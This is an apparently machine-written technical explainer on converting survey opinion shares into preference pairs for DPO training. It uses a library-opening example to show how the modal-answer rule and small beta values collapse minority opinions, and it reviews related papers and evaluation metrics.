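# Converting Survey Opinion Shares into Preference Pairs for Training Language Models

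## Survey shares, preference pairs and what training does with them

Opinion surveys report what share of a group gave each answer to a question. Preference training, a standard way to adjust a language model after it has learned from text, instead needs preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to a prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Researchers who want a model to answer as a population does, for instance to simulate survey respondents, must either convert the survey's percentages into preference pairs or find a training method that uses the percentages directly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the term distributional pluralism for the goal of having a model give each answer about as often as the people it is meant to represent.

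In an invented example, a town asks its residents how often the public library should open on Sundays. Sixty percent answer "every Sunday" (A), 30% "one Sunday a month" (B) and 10% "never" (C). These percentages are the group shares. A, with the largest share, is the modal answer, and B and C are minority answers. With more options, the modal answer can fall well short of half. A model calibrated to this group would answer A about six times in ten, B three times and C once. Under opinion collapse, it would answer A nearly every time. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reported something close to collapse in an early study, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States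 had chosen it.

A single preference pair cannot record the town's shares, because it contains no numbers. "A over B" fits a town that divides 60/30/10 as well as one that divides 98/1/1. A set of pairs can record the shares only through how often each pair appears. Three answers allow six pairs (A over B, B over A and so on). Their frequencies sum to 1, so five of them can vary freely, whereas only two of the three shares can. The same survey can therefore be converted into many different sets of pairs, which may train different models.

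A survey answer also gives less information than a full ranking. A resident who picks A has ranked A above B and C, but the answer doesn't show how they rank B against C. This is the case for 60% of the town's residents.

### Where the shares come from

GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues built, supplies ready-made shares by country. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS). A country's share for an option is the number of its respondents who chose the option divided by the number who answered the question. According to the *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, the file is a table with the question text in one column and a dictionary of "selections" in another. This format is convenient but leaves out individual responses, so nobody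 can tell from it whether the people who gave a minority answer to one question also gave one to the next, or how old they were.

The WVS itself publishes individual records, with one row per respondent. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the WVS and its European sister survey together reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions between 2017 and 2022. Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults, also provides individual records. Researchers can add up records into shares for a country or any smaller group, but they can't recover the records from the shares. Some conversions need the records because they compare one respondent's answer with another's or build pairs for each person.

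Either way, the share depends on choices made before training, including whether to weight the responses. Survey weights correct for groups that are underrepresented or overrepresented in the sample. For the WVS, *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v5.0.0*, by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, documents each sample's inclusion probabilities, from which design weights can be calculated. Suppose that people under 35 make up 20% of the library sample but 30% of the town, and that 26% of them answer "never" (C), compared with 6% of everyone else. Unweighted, C has 10%. Counting each young respondent 1.5 times and each older one 0.875 times raises it to 12%. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used the records of three large surveys unweighted, so their human reference describes the people interviewed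 rather than the population they were sampled from.

Refusals can move a small share further than weights do. Interviewers for the World Values Survey do not read out "don't know" as an option. They enter a code of −1 if the respondent volunteers it, and −2 for no answer or a refusal. Oxford University Press' *Codebook for World Values Survey data*, written for students using the previous wave, tells them to set such negative codes to missing before analysis. Durmus and colleagues, however, include "Don't know" or "DK/Refused" among the answer options for some questions. Say the town interviewed 1,000 people, of whom 540 chose A, 270 chose B, 90 chose C and 100 had no answer. Leaving out the last group gives 60/30/10. Keeping it gives 54/27/9/10, which ranks "don't know" above C ("never"), so pairs built from these shares may well train a model to prefer "don't know" to the town's least popular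 opinion. But leaving the group out treats the 100 as if they would have divided like everybody else. If all 100 opposed Sunday opening but preferred not to say so, the true share of C would be 19%.

Survey shares also have sampling error, and Wu and Bodhwani want the comparison with the model to account for it instead of treating each observed percentage as exact. With 1,200 independent respondents, a share of 10% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. With 60, the smallest group that Skobelev and colleagues admit in their evaluation, the margin is about 7.6 points. In a group that size, a 10% share is six people, and a different sample could plausibly have included two or eleven.

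### Fine-tuning on examples and training on pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of given example answers. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each example answer, averaged over all examples. If the training data contains a hundred copies of the library question, with sixty answered A, thirty B and ten C, a model that can assign any probabilities to the answers reaches the lowest average loss at exactly 60/30/10.

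Training on pairs works through comparisons, and it needs some assumption about how comparisons relate to one another. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score r and sets the probability that option i beats option j at

exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

The odds that i beats j are then exp(r_i − r_j). Equal scores mean even odds, and a difference of 1.1 means odds of about three to one. The odds depend only on differences, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. If A beats B at three to one and B beats C at three to one, the assumption requires A to beat C at nine to one. If the data show different odds for A against C, no set of scores will fit them exactly.

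Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, applies this model to the language model's own probabilities. For a pair with chosen response w and rejected response l, the loss is

−log σ( beta · log[q(w)/ref(w)] − beta · log[q(l)/ref(l)] ),

averaged over all pairs. Here q(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen response, and ref(w) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is a fixed copy of the starting model, usually taken after a round of SFT. q(l) and ref(l) are the same two quantities for the rejected response. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Beta is a positive setting that controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference; smaller values allow larger departures. At the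 start q equals ref, the bracket is zero, and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers it by raising the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that each update puts more weight on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

DPO was designed to select desired responses from those a model could give. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but should not assert in half of its answers. Someone training on survey shares wants nearly the opposite, a model that expresses an opinion in half of its answers if half of people hold it. Whether the DPO loss can serve that purpose depends on where training with it converges.

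### Where the trained model ends

The resting point follows from a short calculation on the loss itself. Take one question and write u_i for beta · log(q_i/ref_i), a measure of how far training has moved option i away from the reference. Look only at the pairs that set i against j, and let s be the fraction of them in which i is the chosen answer. Their average loss is

−s · log σ(u_i − u_j) − (1 − s) · log σ(u_j − u_i),

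and this is smallest when σ(u_i − u_j) equals s. In other words, the gap u_i − u_j settles at the logarithm of the odds s/(1 − s) found in the data. If those odds have the Bradley–Terry form, the logarithm is r_i − r_j. Setting every u_i to r_i plus one common constant then satisfies all the comparisons at once, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 fixes the constant. Undoing the logarithm gives the general result:

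q_i = ref_i · exp(r_i / beta) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref_k · exp(r_k / beta) over all options k. The trained model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability times exp(r_i / beta), rescaled.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the same expression as the policy that maximizes reward r minus a penalty for departing from the reference, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this closed form the key idea of the method. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) assume that chosen and rejected answers are independent draws and derive a similar expression, in which the trained model's probability for each answer is the reference probability times (chosen frequency / rejected frequency)^(1/beta), rescaled. Their theorem is a special case of the formula above, because independent draws produce odds of exactly the Bradley–Terry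 form, with r_i equal to log(chosen frequency / rejected frequency) for answer i. They present the result as free of the Bradley–Terry assumption, which is true in the sense that it does not assume underlying scores.

The calculation also bears on a common explanation of why DPO loses minority answers. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) write in *No Preference Left Behind* that when a dataset contains both "A over B" and "B over A" for the same prompt, the two loss terms can cancel out. They cancel completely only when both directions are equally common. Otherwise they balance at the log-odds, which is finite only because the dataset contains opposing pairs. If it contains only "A over B", the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as B's probability goes to zero.

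Dividing the scores by a beta below 1 favours the modal answer more than the odds in the data do. Suppose that in the pairs about the library, A beats B at three to one, B beats C at three to one and A beats C at nine to one, and that the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. Trained on these pairs with beta at 1, the model ends at 69% A, 23% B and 8% C. With beta at 0.5, it ends at 89%, 10% and 1%. With beta at 0.1, a common setting, A ends at 99.998%, B at about one in 59,000 and C at about one in 3.5 billion. Dividing the scores by 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, which turns almost any lopsided comparison into a near certainty.

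The formula can also be used in reverse. To bring an even-handed reference model to 60/30/10 with beta at 0.1, the odds in each type of pair must equal the tenth root of the ratio between the two options' shares. A must therefore be preferred to B in 51.7% of the A–B pairs, B to C in 52.7% of the B–C pairs, and A to C in 54.5% of the A–C pairs. Someone reading this dataset would think the town was evenly split. Small errors in these percentages also have a large effect. If A were preferred to B in 52.7% of their pairs instead of 51.7%, the trained model would choose A three times as often as B, while the town chooses A only twice as often. Chance alone typically produces an error of one percentage point in 2,500 pairs. For comparison, the smaller training set that Yao and colleagues built from US opinion has about 30 pairs per survey question, and the larger has about 377.

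The formula rests on assumptions that real training only partly meets. The odds must be finite and of Bradley–Terry form, and the comparisons must link all the options, either directly or through other options. Training must run until the loss stops falling, but practitioners usually stop well before that, which leaves the model closer to the reference model than the formula predicts. The model must also be able to set the probability of every option on each question without affecting other questions. A neural network uses the same weights for all questions, so pairs about libraries can shift its answers about museums. Each option must also be one fixed text. When a paragraph expresses the opinion, as in the dialogues of Yao and colleagues, the opinion's probability is spread over all the ways of wording it. The formula is best read as a description of where the loss pulls the model, and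 for minority answers a pull of this strength matters even when training stops halfway.

### Three decisions in any conversion

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes each item of ordinary preference data as a prompt, two responses sampled from a model, and a label drawn from the true probability that people prefer one response to the other. Of these, a survey supplies only the prompt, because its respondents did not compare two responses. Whoever converts the survey has to decide which answer to mark as chosen, which to reject, and how often each pair appears. Yao and colleagues, for example, matched the chosen opinions to the country's survey shares and drew the rejected ones at random.

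How often an answer is rejected affects the trained model as much as how often it is chosen. In Pan and colleagues' formula, the frequencies of rejected answers are in the denominator, under the same exponent as those of chosen answers, so doubling how often C is rejected lowers the model's probability of C exactly as much as halving how often it is chosen. Pan and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that better chosen responses consistently improve a DPO-trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones makes little difference, but this finding is about quality rather than frequency. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) gives a closed form for the ideal rejected answers when the chosen ones come from the reference model. In the library example, with beta at 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, the rejected answers should be A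 30.6% of the time, B 32.8% and C 36.6%. The chosen answers would then be evenly split, and the rejected ones alone would bring the model to the town's 60/30/10.

An answer can also end up in none of the pairs. Pan and colleagues prove that the DPO loss does not directly raise or lower the model's probability of giving that answer, so the probability changes only through rescaling as other answers become more or less likely.

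"How often" covers two quantities. The first is the split between "A over B" and "B over A", which sets the odds and therefore the end point of training. The second is the total number of A–B pairs in both directions, which does not appear in the general formula. The total still matters when no set of scores fits the odds, because training then settles on a compromise that gives more weight to the more numerous comparisons. It also matters when training stops early. In theory, copying every A–B pair ten times changes little, but removing the few pairs in which B wins makes the odds infinite and so greatly changes the end point.

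### Four measures of what survived

Comparing a model with a group requires the model's own answer shares. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual method, which is to take the model's probabilities for the answer labels and rescale them to sum to 1. The order of the options can affect the result.

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures the difference between two sets of shares, and 0 means that they are identical. The calculation first averages the two sets to get a midpoint. For each set, it then takes the logarithm of every share divided by the corresponding midpoint share, and averages these logarithms using the set's own shares as weights. The distance is the square root of the average of the two results. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same quantity without the square root, and Wu and Bodhwani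 ask researchers to state which of the two they report and the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the distance runs from 0 to 1. Durmus and colleagues report 1 minus the distance, so that higher values mean more similar shares.

For answers on an ordered scale, the Wasserstein-1 distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one set of shares into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one step gives a distance of 0.1, and moving them by two steps gives 0.2. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) uses this distance alongside dispersion retention, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as the human answers, and a value of 0.5 means they have half the standard deviation and a quarter of the variance. Both measures need a number for each answer,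 but "don't know" has no natural place on the scale.

The collision ratio needs no scale. It is the probability that two independent answers from the model agree, divided by the probability that two human answers agree. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers have too little diversity. In the town, two residents agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If a model answers 90/9/1, two of its answers agree with probability 0.81 + 0.0081 + 0.0001, or about 0.82, so the ratio is 0.82/0.46, about 1.8. In a small sample, the sum of squares is slightly too high because it also pairs each respondent with themselves. Skobelev and colleagues avoid this by counting only pairs of distinct respondents. With 60 people divided 36, 18 and 6, this lowers the human figure from 0.46 to 0.45.

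The table gives all four measures for that model and for one with the town's shares reversed, with A, B and C scored 1, 2 and 3.

| Model's shares (A/B/C) | Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) | Wasserstein-1 distance | Dispersion retention | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90/9/1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 10/30/60 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

The reversed model gets perfect scores for dispersion retention and the collision ratio, even though it tells most people that the library should never open on Sundays. These metrics measure how varied the answers are but not which answers the model gives, so they should be reported with one of the two distances.

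## Choosing the most common answer and rejecting another at random

The simplest way to turn survey shares into preference pairs is to make the most common answer the chosen response in every pair and draw the rejected response at random from the other answers. For the library question, this gives "A over B" and "A over C" in roughly equal numbers and no other pairs. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *A-IPO* to build the GlobalOpinionQA-Ext dataset, on which they compared DPO with their own method.

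### The construction of GlobalOpinionQA-Ext

Wang and colleagues started from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset Durmus and colleagues assembled that gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. They used only the United States data, though the rule would work for any country in the dataset.

They first had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite every answer option in various conversational forms. "Every Sunday" might become a short reply from someone who wants the library open each weekend. Each option counts as a separate "intention", meaning the opinion a reply should express. They then marked the option with the largest share as preferred and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. The dataset has 4,960 examples, split into 3,968 for training, 496 for validation and 496 for testing.

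The models were GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, both small and old by current standards. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses produced the reference model, and preference training then used a beta of 0.1.

### What the rule discards

The pairs show which answer came first but not by how much. A country that splits 51/49 and one that splits 99/1 yield the same pairs, so no training method can recover the difference from them. In both countries, the leading answer wins 100% of its pairs. By the formula in the previous section, with beta at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, it should win 50.1% of its pairs for DPO to end at 51/49, and 61.3% for DPO to end at 99/1.

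With three or more answers, this method also loses the order of the minority answers. In the library survey, B has three times C's share, but the random draw rejects them equally often. Towns that divided 60/10/30 or 34/33/33 would produce the same data as the one that divided 60/30/10.

Narrow leads also make the rule sensitive to sampling error. Suppose 51% of a country favours one of two answers and a pollster interviews 1,200 people at random. In about one sample in four, the other answer comes out ahead. The measured shares then differ from the true shares by only a point or two, but every pair for that question marks the less popular answer as preferred.

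*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) suggests that the size of the lead can matter a good deal. Its experiment used CDEval, a benchmark of two-option questions about everyday decisions in which each option expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. Reward models, which score responses, were trained on pairs that favoured one side in 100%, 75% or 55% of the questions, and Llama-3.1 was then trained to earn high scores. Under the strongest optimization, the favoured side was the likelier answer on 92% of held-out questions with unanimous pairs, 93% with the 75/25 mix and 70% with the 55/45 mix. Dissent in a quarter of the pairs therefore did not limit the shift, but a nearly even division did. The modal rule would have made all three datasets unanimous. The disagreement was spread across questions, with one pair for each,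 so it only loosely resembles a population that divides on every question.

### A loss with no finite minimum

DPO settles at a finite gap between two answers only if the data contains pairs in both directions, and the modal rule leaves none. With u_i again standing for beta · log(q_i/ref_i), the average loss on the library question is

−½ · log σ(u_A − u_B) − ½ · log σ(u_A − u_C).

Each term falls toward zero as its gap widens but never reaches it. Raising beta doesn't create a stopping point, because the log-odds in the data are infinite and stay infinite when divided by any beta. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) makes the same argument, following Azar and colleagues: if one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in score, and the losing response's optimal probability is zero at every finite beta.

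If A, B and C are the only possible outputs, A's probability must approach 1. A model that writes free text can also give other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can fall by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, regardless of the chosen one's, and that both can become less likely at once. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, some models that minimize the loss assign nearly all probability to responses absent from the training data. So A might become less likely while a reply such as "it depends on the budget" becomes more likely. A's share of the total probability of the three survey answers would still approach 1, because the loss approaches zero only as A becomes infinitely more likely than B and than C.

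In practice, only the decision to stop training limits the collapse, and at a common beta the loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C equal probability, and training has moved them to 90%, 5% and 5%. With beta at 0.1, the average loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.56, and each pair still has 86% of its initial weight in an update. When A reaches 99.9%, each pair still has 64% of its initial weight. To bring the loss down to 0.1, the model would have to make A about six billion times as likely as B.

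Wang and colleagues checked their models every 1,000 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. This is a form of early stopping, but the validation pairs follow the same rule as the training pairs, so they don't penalize a model for no longer giving answers B and C. Their reference model also came from supervised fine-tuning on a single answer per question. The loss in that fine-tuning is lowest when the model gives the answer a probability of 100%, so DPO starts from a model already trained towards the modal answer.

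No pair compares the losing answers with each other. If the model can set each answer's score freely and the two kinds of pair are equally common, the scores of B and C fall at the same rate. The ratio of their probabilities then stays the same as in the reference model, and the town's three-to-one preference for B over C has no effect. If the question contributes only one pair, only one minority answer is pushed down, and it is chosen at random. If that pair is "A over B", a model that started with equal probabilities for all three answers gives A about 77%, B 4% and C 18% by the time A is 18 times as likely as B. C is then well ahead of B, although C appeared in no pair and three times as many residents chose B.

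Dierking and colleagues tested DPO on pairs in which one side always wins. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on 219 CDEval questions for each cultural value, showing each question with its options in both orders, and set beta at 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. At every setting, the trained side became the more likely answer on nearly all held-out questions, as the calculation predicts.

### What A-IPO's scores measure

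Wang and colleagues developed A-IPO because, in their account, DPO tends to favour majority views and overlook minority opinions. Their method adds a classifier that infers the user's intention from the prompt and retrieved background facts. Training then rewards responses that are similar to that intention. In their analysis, this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a pair, equal to a weight times the difference in similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. This addition can weaken a pair's effect on training, but the loss still has no minimum when the same answer always wins.

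Three metrics score the responses themselves, two of them with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate is the percentage of test questions on which GPT-4 prefers the model's response to the one in the test set. Response–intention consistency is the percentage on which GPT-4 finds that the response faithfully expresses the specified intention. Response similarity measures how close the response is in meaning to a reference response, using numerical representations of the two texts from another model, Sentence-BERT. The preference methods differ little in response similarity on GlobalOpinionQA-Ext. With GPT2-Large, DPO scores 36.5, GDPO 36.6 and A-IPO 37.6. GDPO is Group Distributional Preference Optimization, a method by Yao and colleagues that also trains on the shares. The table gives the win rate and the consistency for the same dataset.

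| Method | Win rate, GPT2-Large | Consistency, GPT2-Large | Win rate, Pythia-2.8B | Consistency, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.3 | 50.8 | 25.4 | 12.1 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 49.0 | 35.1 | 19.6 |
| DPO | 48.8 | 70.1 | 44.2 | 24.8 |
| GDPO | 49.3 | 70.7 | 45.3 | 26.5 |
| A-IPO | 53.2 | 77.8 | 47.4 | 37.9 |

A-IPO scores highest on every measure. The paper's headline gain on this dataset, 54.6 points over Pythia before fine-tuning, comes from a different score, for the intention that the classifier infers. On that score, A-IPO's gain over DPO is 16.9 points.

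None of these scores can show whether a model still gives minority answers. The target on this dataset is the most common American answer, so a model that always gives that answer meets the target perfectly. If the specified intention is the preferred option, as the construction implies, a model calibrated to the library town would express it only 60% of the time, and the figure would be lower on many real questions. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) found that people gave the most common answer 49.98% of the time on a set of World Values Survey questions, a rate that most of the paper's fine-tuned models exceeded. On questions like those, a perfectly calibrated model would have a consistency of about 50, some 20 points below GPT2-Large trained with DPO. The near tie between DPO and GDPO is therefore weak evidence about GDPO, because the test doesn't measure how well a model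 matches the shares.

The method is meant for cases where a majority and a minority have conflicting preferences, which Wang and colleagues argue no single scoring function can satisfy. GlobalOpinionQA-Ext also contains no such conflicts, because every pair for a question has the same preferred answer.

Their evidence about minorities comes from another dataset, REAL-PREF, which has 7,303 prompts about food, religion, health and similar topics. Each prompt contains clues to the person's background, such as a name or a place, and GPT-4 wrote a preferred and a rejected response to it. GPT2-Large reached a win rate of 68.1 when trained with A-IPO, compared with 58.6 with DPO. This is reasonable evidence that the method helps a model respond to clues about who is asking. But the scores are averages over all prompts, with no separate figure for minority groups, and they don't show how often the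 model would express a minority opinion without such clues.

### One-sided training on Pew's records

A second experiment by Dierking and colleagues shows more clearly how training towards one answer per question affects survey opinions. They used supervised fine-tuning with a single correct label per question rather than preference pairs. As with the chosen answers in GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, they took a group's most common answer as the label and discarded the rest.

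They pooled individual records from 124 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel and compared very liberal Democrats with very conservative Republicans, and atheists with Protestants. They reduced each question to two opposing answers, for example by merging "strongly favor" with "favor". A question stayed in the dataset only if the two groups' weighted majorities chose opposite answers and each exceeded 65%. This left 719 political questions, 345 of them for training, and 97 religious ones, 47 of them for training. They then trained a separate model towards each group's majority positions.

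Their main measure, default collapse, is the percentage of held-out questions on which the trained group's answer is more likely when the prompt names no group. They averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options. Before training, the model favoured the liberal answer on 82% of the political questions and the conservative answer on about 18%, so the measure averaged 50% across the two runs. After training, the average was 93% on politics and 89% on religion. The religious figure comes from 50 held-out questions, so one question changes a run's result by two points.

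The 93% measures how often the model favors the majority's answer, not how much probability it gives that answer. A model that gave the majority's answer a probability of 51% on every question would score 100%, as would one that gave it 99%. Because a model could in principle score 100% while preserving a large minority, the measure is weaker evidence of opinion collapse than a comparison of shares would be.

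The experiment also does not show what happened to dissent within each group. Up to 35% of very liberal Democrats could disagree with their group on a question that passed the filter, but the labels don't reflect that disagreement. Dierking and colleagues did measure steerability, counting a question as steerable if the model chose each group's answer when told to answer as that group would. The share of steerable questions fell from 46% to 31% on politics and from 42% to 32% on religion.

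### Means, medians and most common labels

Work on the World Values Survey often makes a similar reduction before training. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, converted the responses to each question into one label in three ways, using the mean, the median and the most common answer. They had a language model rewrite each of 94 questions 20 times and trained models with about eight or nine billion parameters to predict the label.

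Predictions were most accurate with median labels and least accurate with the most common answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that the most common answer did poorly because it ignores the order of the scale. Their error measure is the distance between a predicted label and a constructed one, so it measures how well models learn each summary, not how well the summary represents the respondents.

In the library town, the three summaries nearly agree. With A, B and C scored 1, 2 and 3, the most common answer and the median are both A, which is always the case when more than half of the responses are A. The mean is 1.5, halfway between "every Sunday" (A) and "one Sunday a month" (B), so using it to choose an answer requires a rounding rule.

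The most common answer can differ from the mean and median when opinion is polarized. Suppose responses on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" divide 40/5/10/5/40. The mean and median are both 3, the neutral answer, which only 10% gave. A preference pair based on either would mark the neutral answer as chosen, and half of the random draws would reject an answer that 40% gave. The two extremes tie for the most common answer. If one respondent switches from one extreme to the other, the tie breaks and the label becomes a strong opinion on one side, even though the country is still almost evenly divided.

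The median can be just as unstable. Qi and colleagues show that a single response can move it from one end of the scale to the other. If 600 people strongly disagree and 601 strongly agree, the median is "strongly agree", but it becomes "strongly disagree" if one person switches sides. The same switch moves the mean by 4/1,201, or about 0.003 points. The mean is the steadiest of the three, but a country can have a mean of 3 whether everyone is neutral or nobody is. Qi and colleagues recommend that future work use the raw distribution instead of these labels.

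### When one answer per country is enough

The modal rule suits tasks that call for a single answer. If the task is to guess what a random resident of the library town said, and only an exact match counts, the best strategy is to always guess A. This guess is right 60% of the time, while a model that answers 60/30/10 matches the resident 46% of the time. The rule also requires only published shares, so it works for datasets such as GlobalOpinionQA that omit individual records.

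This method can also separate countries. If a neighbouring town divides 30/60/10, its chosen answer is B, and a model given the town's name in the prompt receives a clear signal to answer differently. This works best when the leads are large, because countries at 51/49 and 49/51 get opposite labels although they barely differ.

A stronger defence is that a narrow default does little harm if users can override it. Dierking and colleagues accept such a default as a fallback for prompts that give no context, and their results show that a model whose default has collapsed to one side can sometimes still give the other side's answer when prompted. In their DPO runs, steerability stayed above 80% with beta at 2 but fell below 25% with beta at 0.05, even though the default had collapsed in both. On the Pew questions, they trained the collapsed models further to recognize which answer belongs to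 which group. Steerability rose to 66% on politics and 78% on religion, higher than before any training, while the default stayed at 90% and 89%. This may be good enough for an assistant that learns a user's views during a conversation. But the prompt for a simulated survey of the whole town doesn't specify a side, so the residents who want the library closed on Sundays would still be missing from the results.

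## Drawing preferred answers in proportion to the shares

Under the modal rule, the answer from residents who want the library closed on Sundays is never the chosen response. An obvious fix is to choose each answer as often as people gave it. Among a hundred pairs about the library, A is then chosen in 60, B in 30 and C in 10, and the rejected answer is drawn at random from the other two. Yao and colleagues built their training data this way and found that plain DPO still skewed towards majority opinion. They presented a replacement, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

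### Dialogues for three countries

Yao and colleagues took the shares for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa from GlobalOpinionQA and trained a separate model for each country. They generated dialogues in which a survey question becomes a conversational prompt and each reply expresses one of the survey's answers.

Yao and colleagues' conference slides include an example question about what the availability of products from different parts of the world means for the country. Half of the group answers "very good", 30% "somewhat good", and 10% each "somewhat bad" and "very bad". The reply for "somewhat good" describes the variety of foreign products as a sign of growth. The reply for "somewhat bad" first acknowledges pros and cons, then says it is nice to have the products, and then calls for support for the local economy. Someone who saw only this second reply could easily think it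 was neutral. The training data relies on the label each reply was generated with, so any such ambiguity goes into the model unnoticed.

Proportional drawing preserves the size of each lead and the order of the minority answers, which the modal rule discards. This information is carried only by the frequencies of the pairs, so each question needs many pairs. With 30 pairs per question, about the size of the smaller US set, C would be the chosen answer three times on average. If the draws are independent, there is a 4% chance that C is never chosen, and a 55% chance for an answer with a 2% share. As in the one-sided case, the model's probability for an answer that is only ever rejected falls towards zero at any beta. With 377 pairs per question, as in the larger US set, the chance that an answer with a 2% share is never chosen is about one in 2,000.

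### The end point of plain DPO

The following derivation assumes, as before, that the model can set each answer's probability freely and that training runs until the loss stops falling. Let p_i be the share of answer i among n answers. The pair "i over j" arises when the first draw gives i, with probability p_i, and the second gives j, with probability 1/(n − 1). The reverse pair has probability p_j/(n − 1). The factor 1/(n − 1) cancels, so the odds that i beats j are

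p_i / p_j.

In the library data, "A over B" makes up 30% of all pairs and "B over A" 15%, which gives odds of two to one. For A against C the figures are 30% and 5%, or six to one, and for B against C they are 15% and 5%, or three to one. Two times three is six, so the odds have exactly the Bradley–Terry form, with each answer's score equal to the logarithm of its share. Putting r_i = log p_i into the general formula gives

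q_i = ref_i · p_i^(1/beta) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) prove the general version of this result in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* and supply a computer-checked proof in Lean. They treat DPO as a voting rule that takes comparisons and a reference model and returns a probability for each answer. They show that the general formula gives the rule's only optimum, with exp(r_i) as the strength of answer i. The theorem requires a chain of wins from every answer to every other. With proportional drawing, this holds once each answer has been chosen over enough of the others.

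The strengths are the values at which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and they usually have to be found numerically. The library shares meet this condition. Of a hundred pairs, 45 compare A with B, and strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 predict that A wins 30 of them. Another 35 compare A with C, and A should win 30 of those too, which matches A's actual total of 60 wins. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's optimum generally has no closed form and is defined only implicitly. The simple p^(1/beta) expression therefore depends on drawing the rejected answers at random, and it can fail if they are drawn another way, such as from other respondents.

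The formula of Pan and colleagues is also easy to misapply. It divides how often an answer is chosen by how often it is rejected, and it holds only when the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. Here they are not, because an answer cannot be paired with itself. As a result, A is rejected in 20% of the finished dataset's pairs, B in 35% and C in 45%. With beta at 1 and a uniform reference model, dividing the shares by these figures would predict about 74/21/5, but training actually ends at 60/30/10.

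The table shows where training ends for the town under two reference models. One gives the three answers equal probability and the other already matches the shares. The figures are rounded percentages for A, B and C.

| Beta | Even reference | Reference already at 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47/33/19 | 70/25/5 |
| 1 | 60/30/10 | 78/20/2 |
| 0.5 | 78/20/2 | 89/11/0.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.9/0.1/under 0.001 | 99.95/0.05/under 0.001 |

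Only the cell with beta at 1 and an even reference reproduces the town's shares. There, DPO on proportional pairs gives the same result as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Lowering beta to 0.1 raises A's lead over B from two to one to 1,024 to one, and its lead over C from six to one to about 60 million to one.

Yao and colleagues set beta to 0.1 and used a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. If that fine-tuning succeeded, their experiment belongs in the bottom right cell of the table.

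### Counting the survey twice

In the right-hand column, a model that starts out perfectly calibrated ends up worse at every beta because the same survey enters the calculation twice. Holliday and colleagues note that DPO can be read as a generalized form of Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior and the pairs are new evidence. A reference model that has learned 60/30/10 from the survey already contains that evidence. Training on the pairs then counts it again as if it were independent, and at beta 0.1 it is counted ten more times.

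The same algebra shows which rejected answers would leave a calibrated reference unchanged. According to the formula in *Differential Information Distribution*, if the reference model is both the source of the chosen answers and the target, the rejected answers must follow its distribution too. In the town, A would have to make up 60% of the rejected draws. "A over B" would then be as common as "B over A", and likewise for every other pair, so training would not change the model. A uniform draw rejects A too rarely and C too often to produce this balance.

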